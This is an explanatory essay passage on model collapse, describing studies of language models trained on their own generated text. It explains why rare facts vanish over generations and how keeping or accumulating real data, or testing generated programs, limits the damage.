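Successors may also lose facts that earlier models had learned. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text the first had written, and continued for several generations. The text got steadily worse. Given the start of a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows and bears little resemblance to the original text.

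Rare facts disappear because each model learns from a limited sample. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the first model's sentences mentions a rare disease, and that each later model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the one before and reproduces the frequencies it saw. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first sample doesn't mention the disease, in which case no later model will mention it either. After ten generations, the chance that mentions of the disease have disappeared rises to about 84 per cent. A developer could begin with a system that gave every disease a reasonable probability and end with one that gave some of them zero, which is the kind of starting point Bostrom warned about.

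Developers don't have to discard the original text, so this finding doesn't predict what will happen to their systems. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of it in every generation, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where each generation's text is added to all the earlier text. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error after ten generations ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, each new round is a smaller part of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These contributions never add up to more than π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.65 times its original size. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models.

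Mixing in real data doesn't always prevent the harm from synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show in *Strong Model Collapse*, using another simplified setting, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They assume that the synthetic data are unfiltered and differ systematically from the real data. A company that runs each generated program before training on it is in a better position, because the test adds information that the previous model may not have had.

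Even where adding human text works, it mainly protects against forgetting. It restores information about the rare disease because people continue to write about it. It does little to correct a false belief that is common in both human text and the model's own writing, such as a popular myth about diet. Sampling is unlikely to remove the myth because it appears so often, and adding more of the same human text repeats it. As with the superstition about broken mirrors, only text that would be different if the myth were true can correct it.
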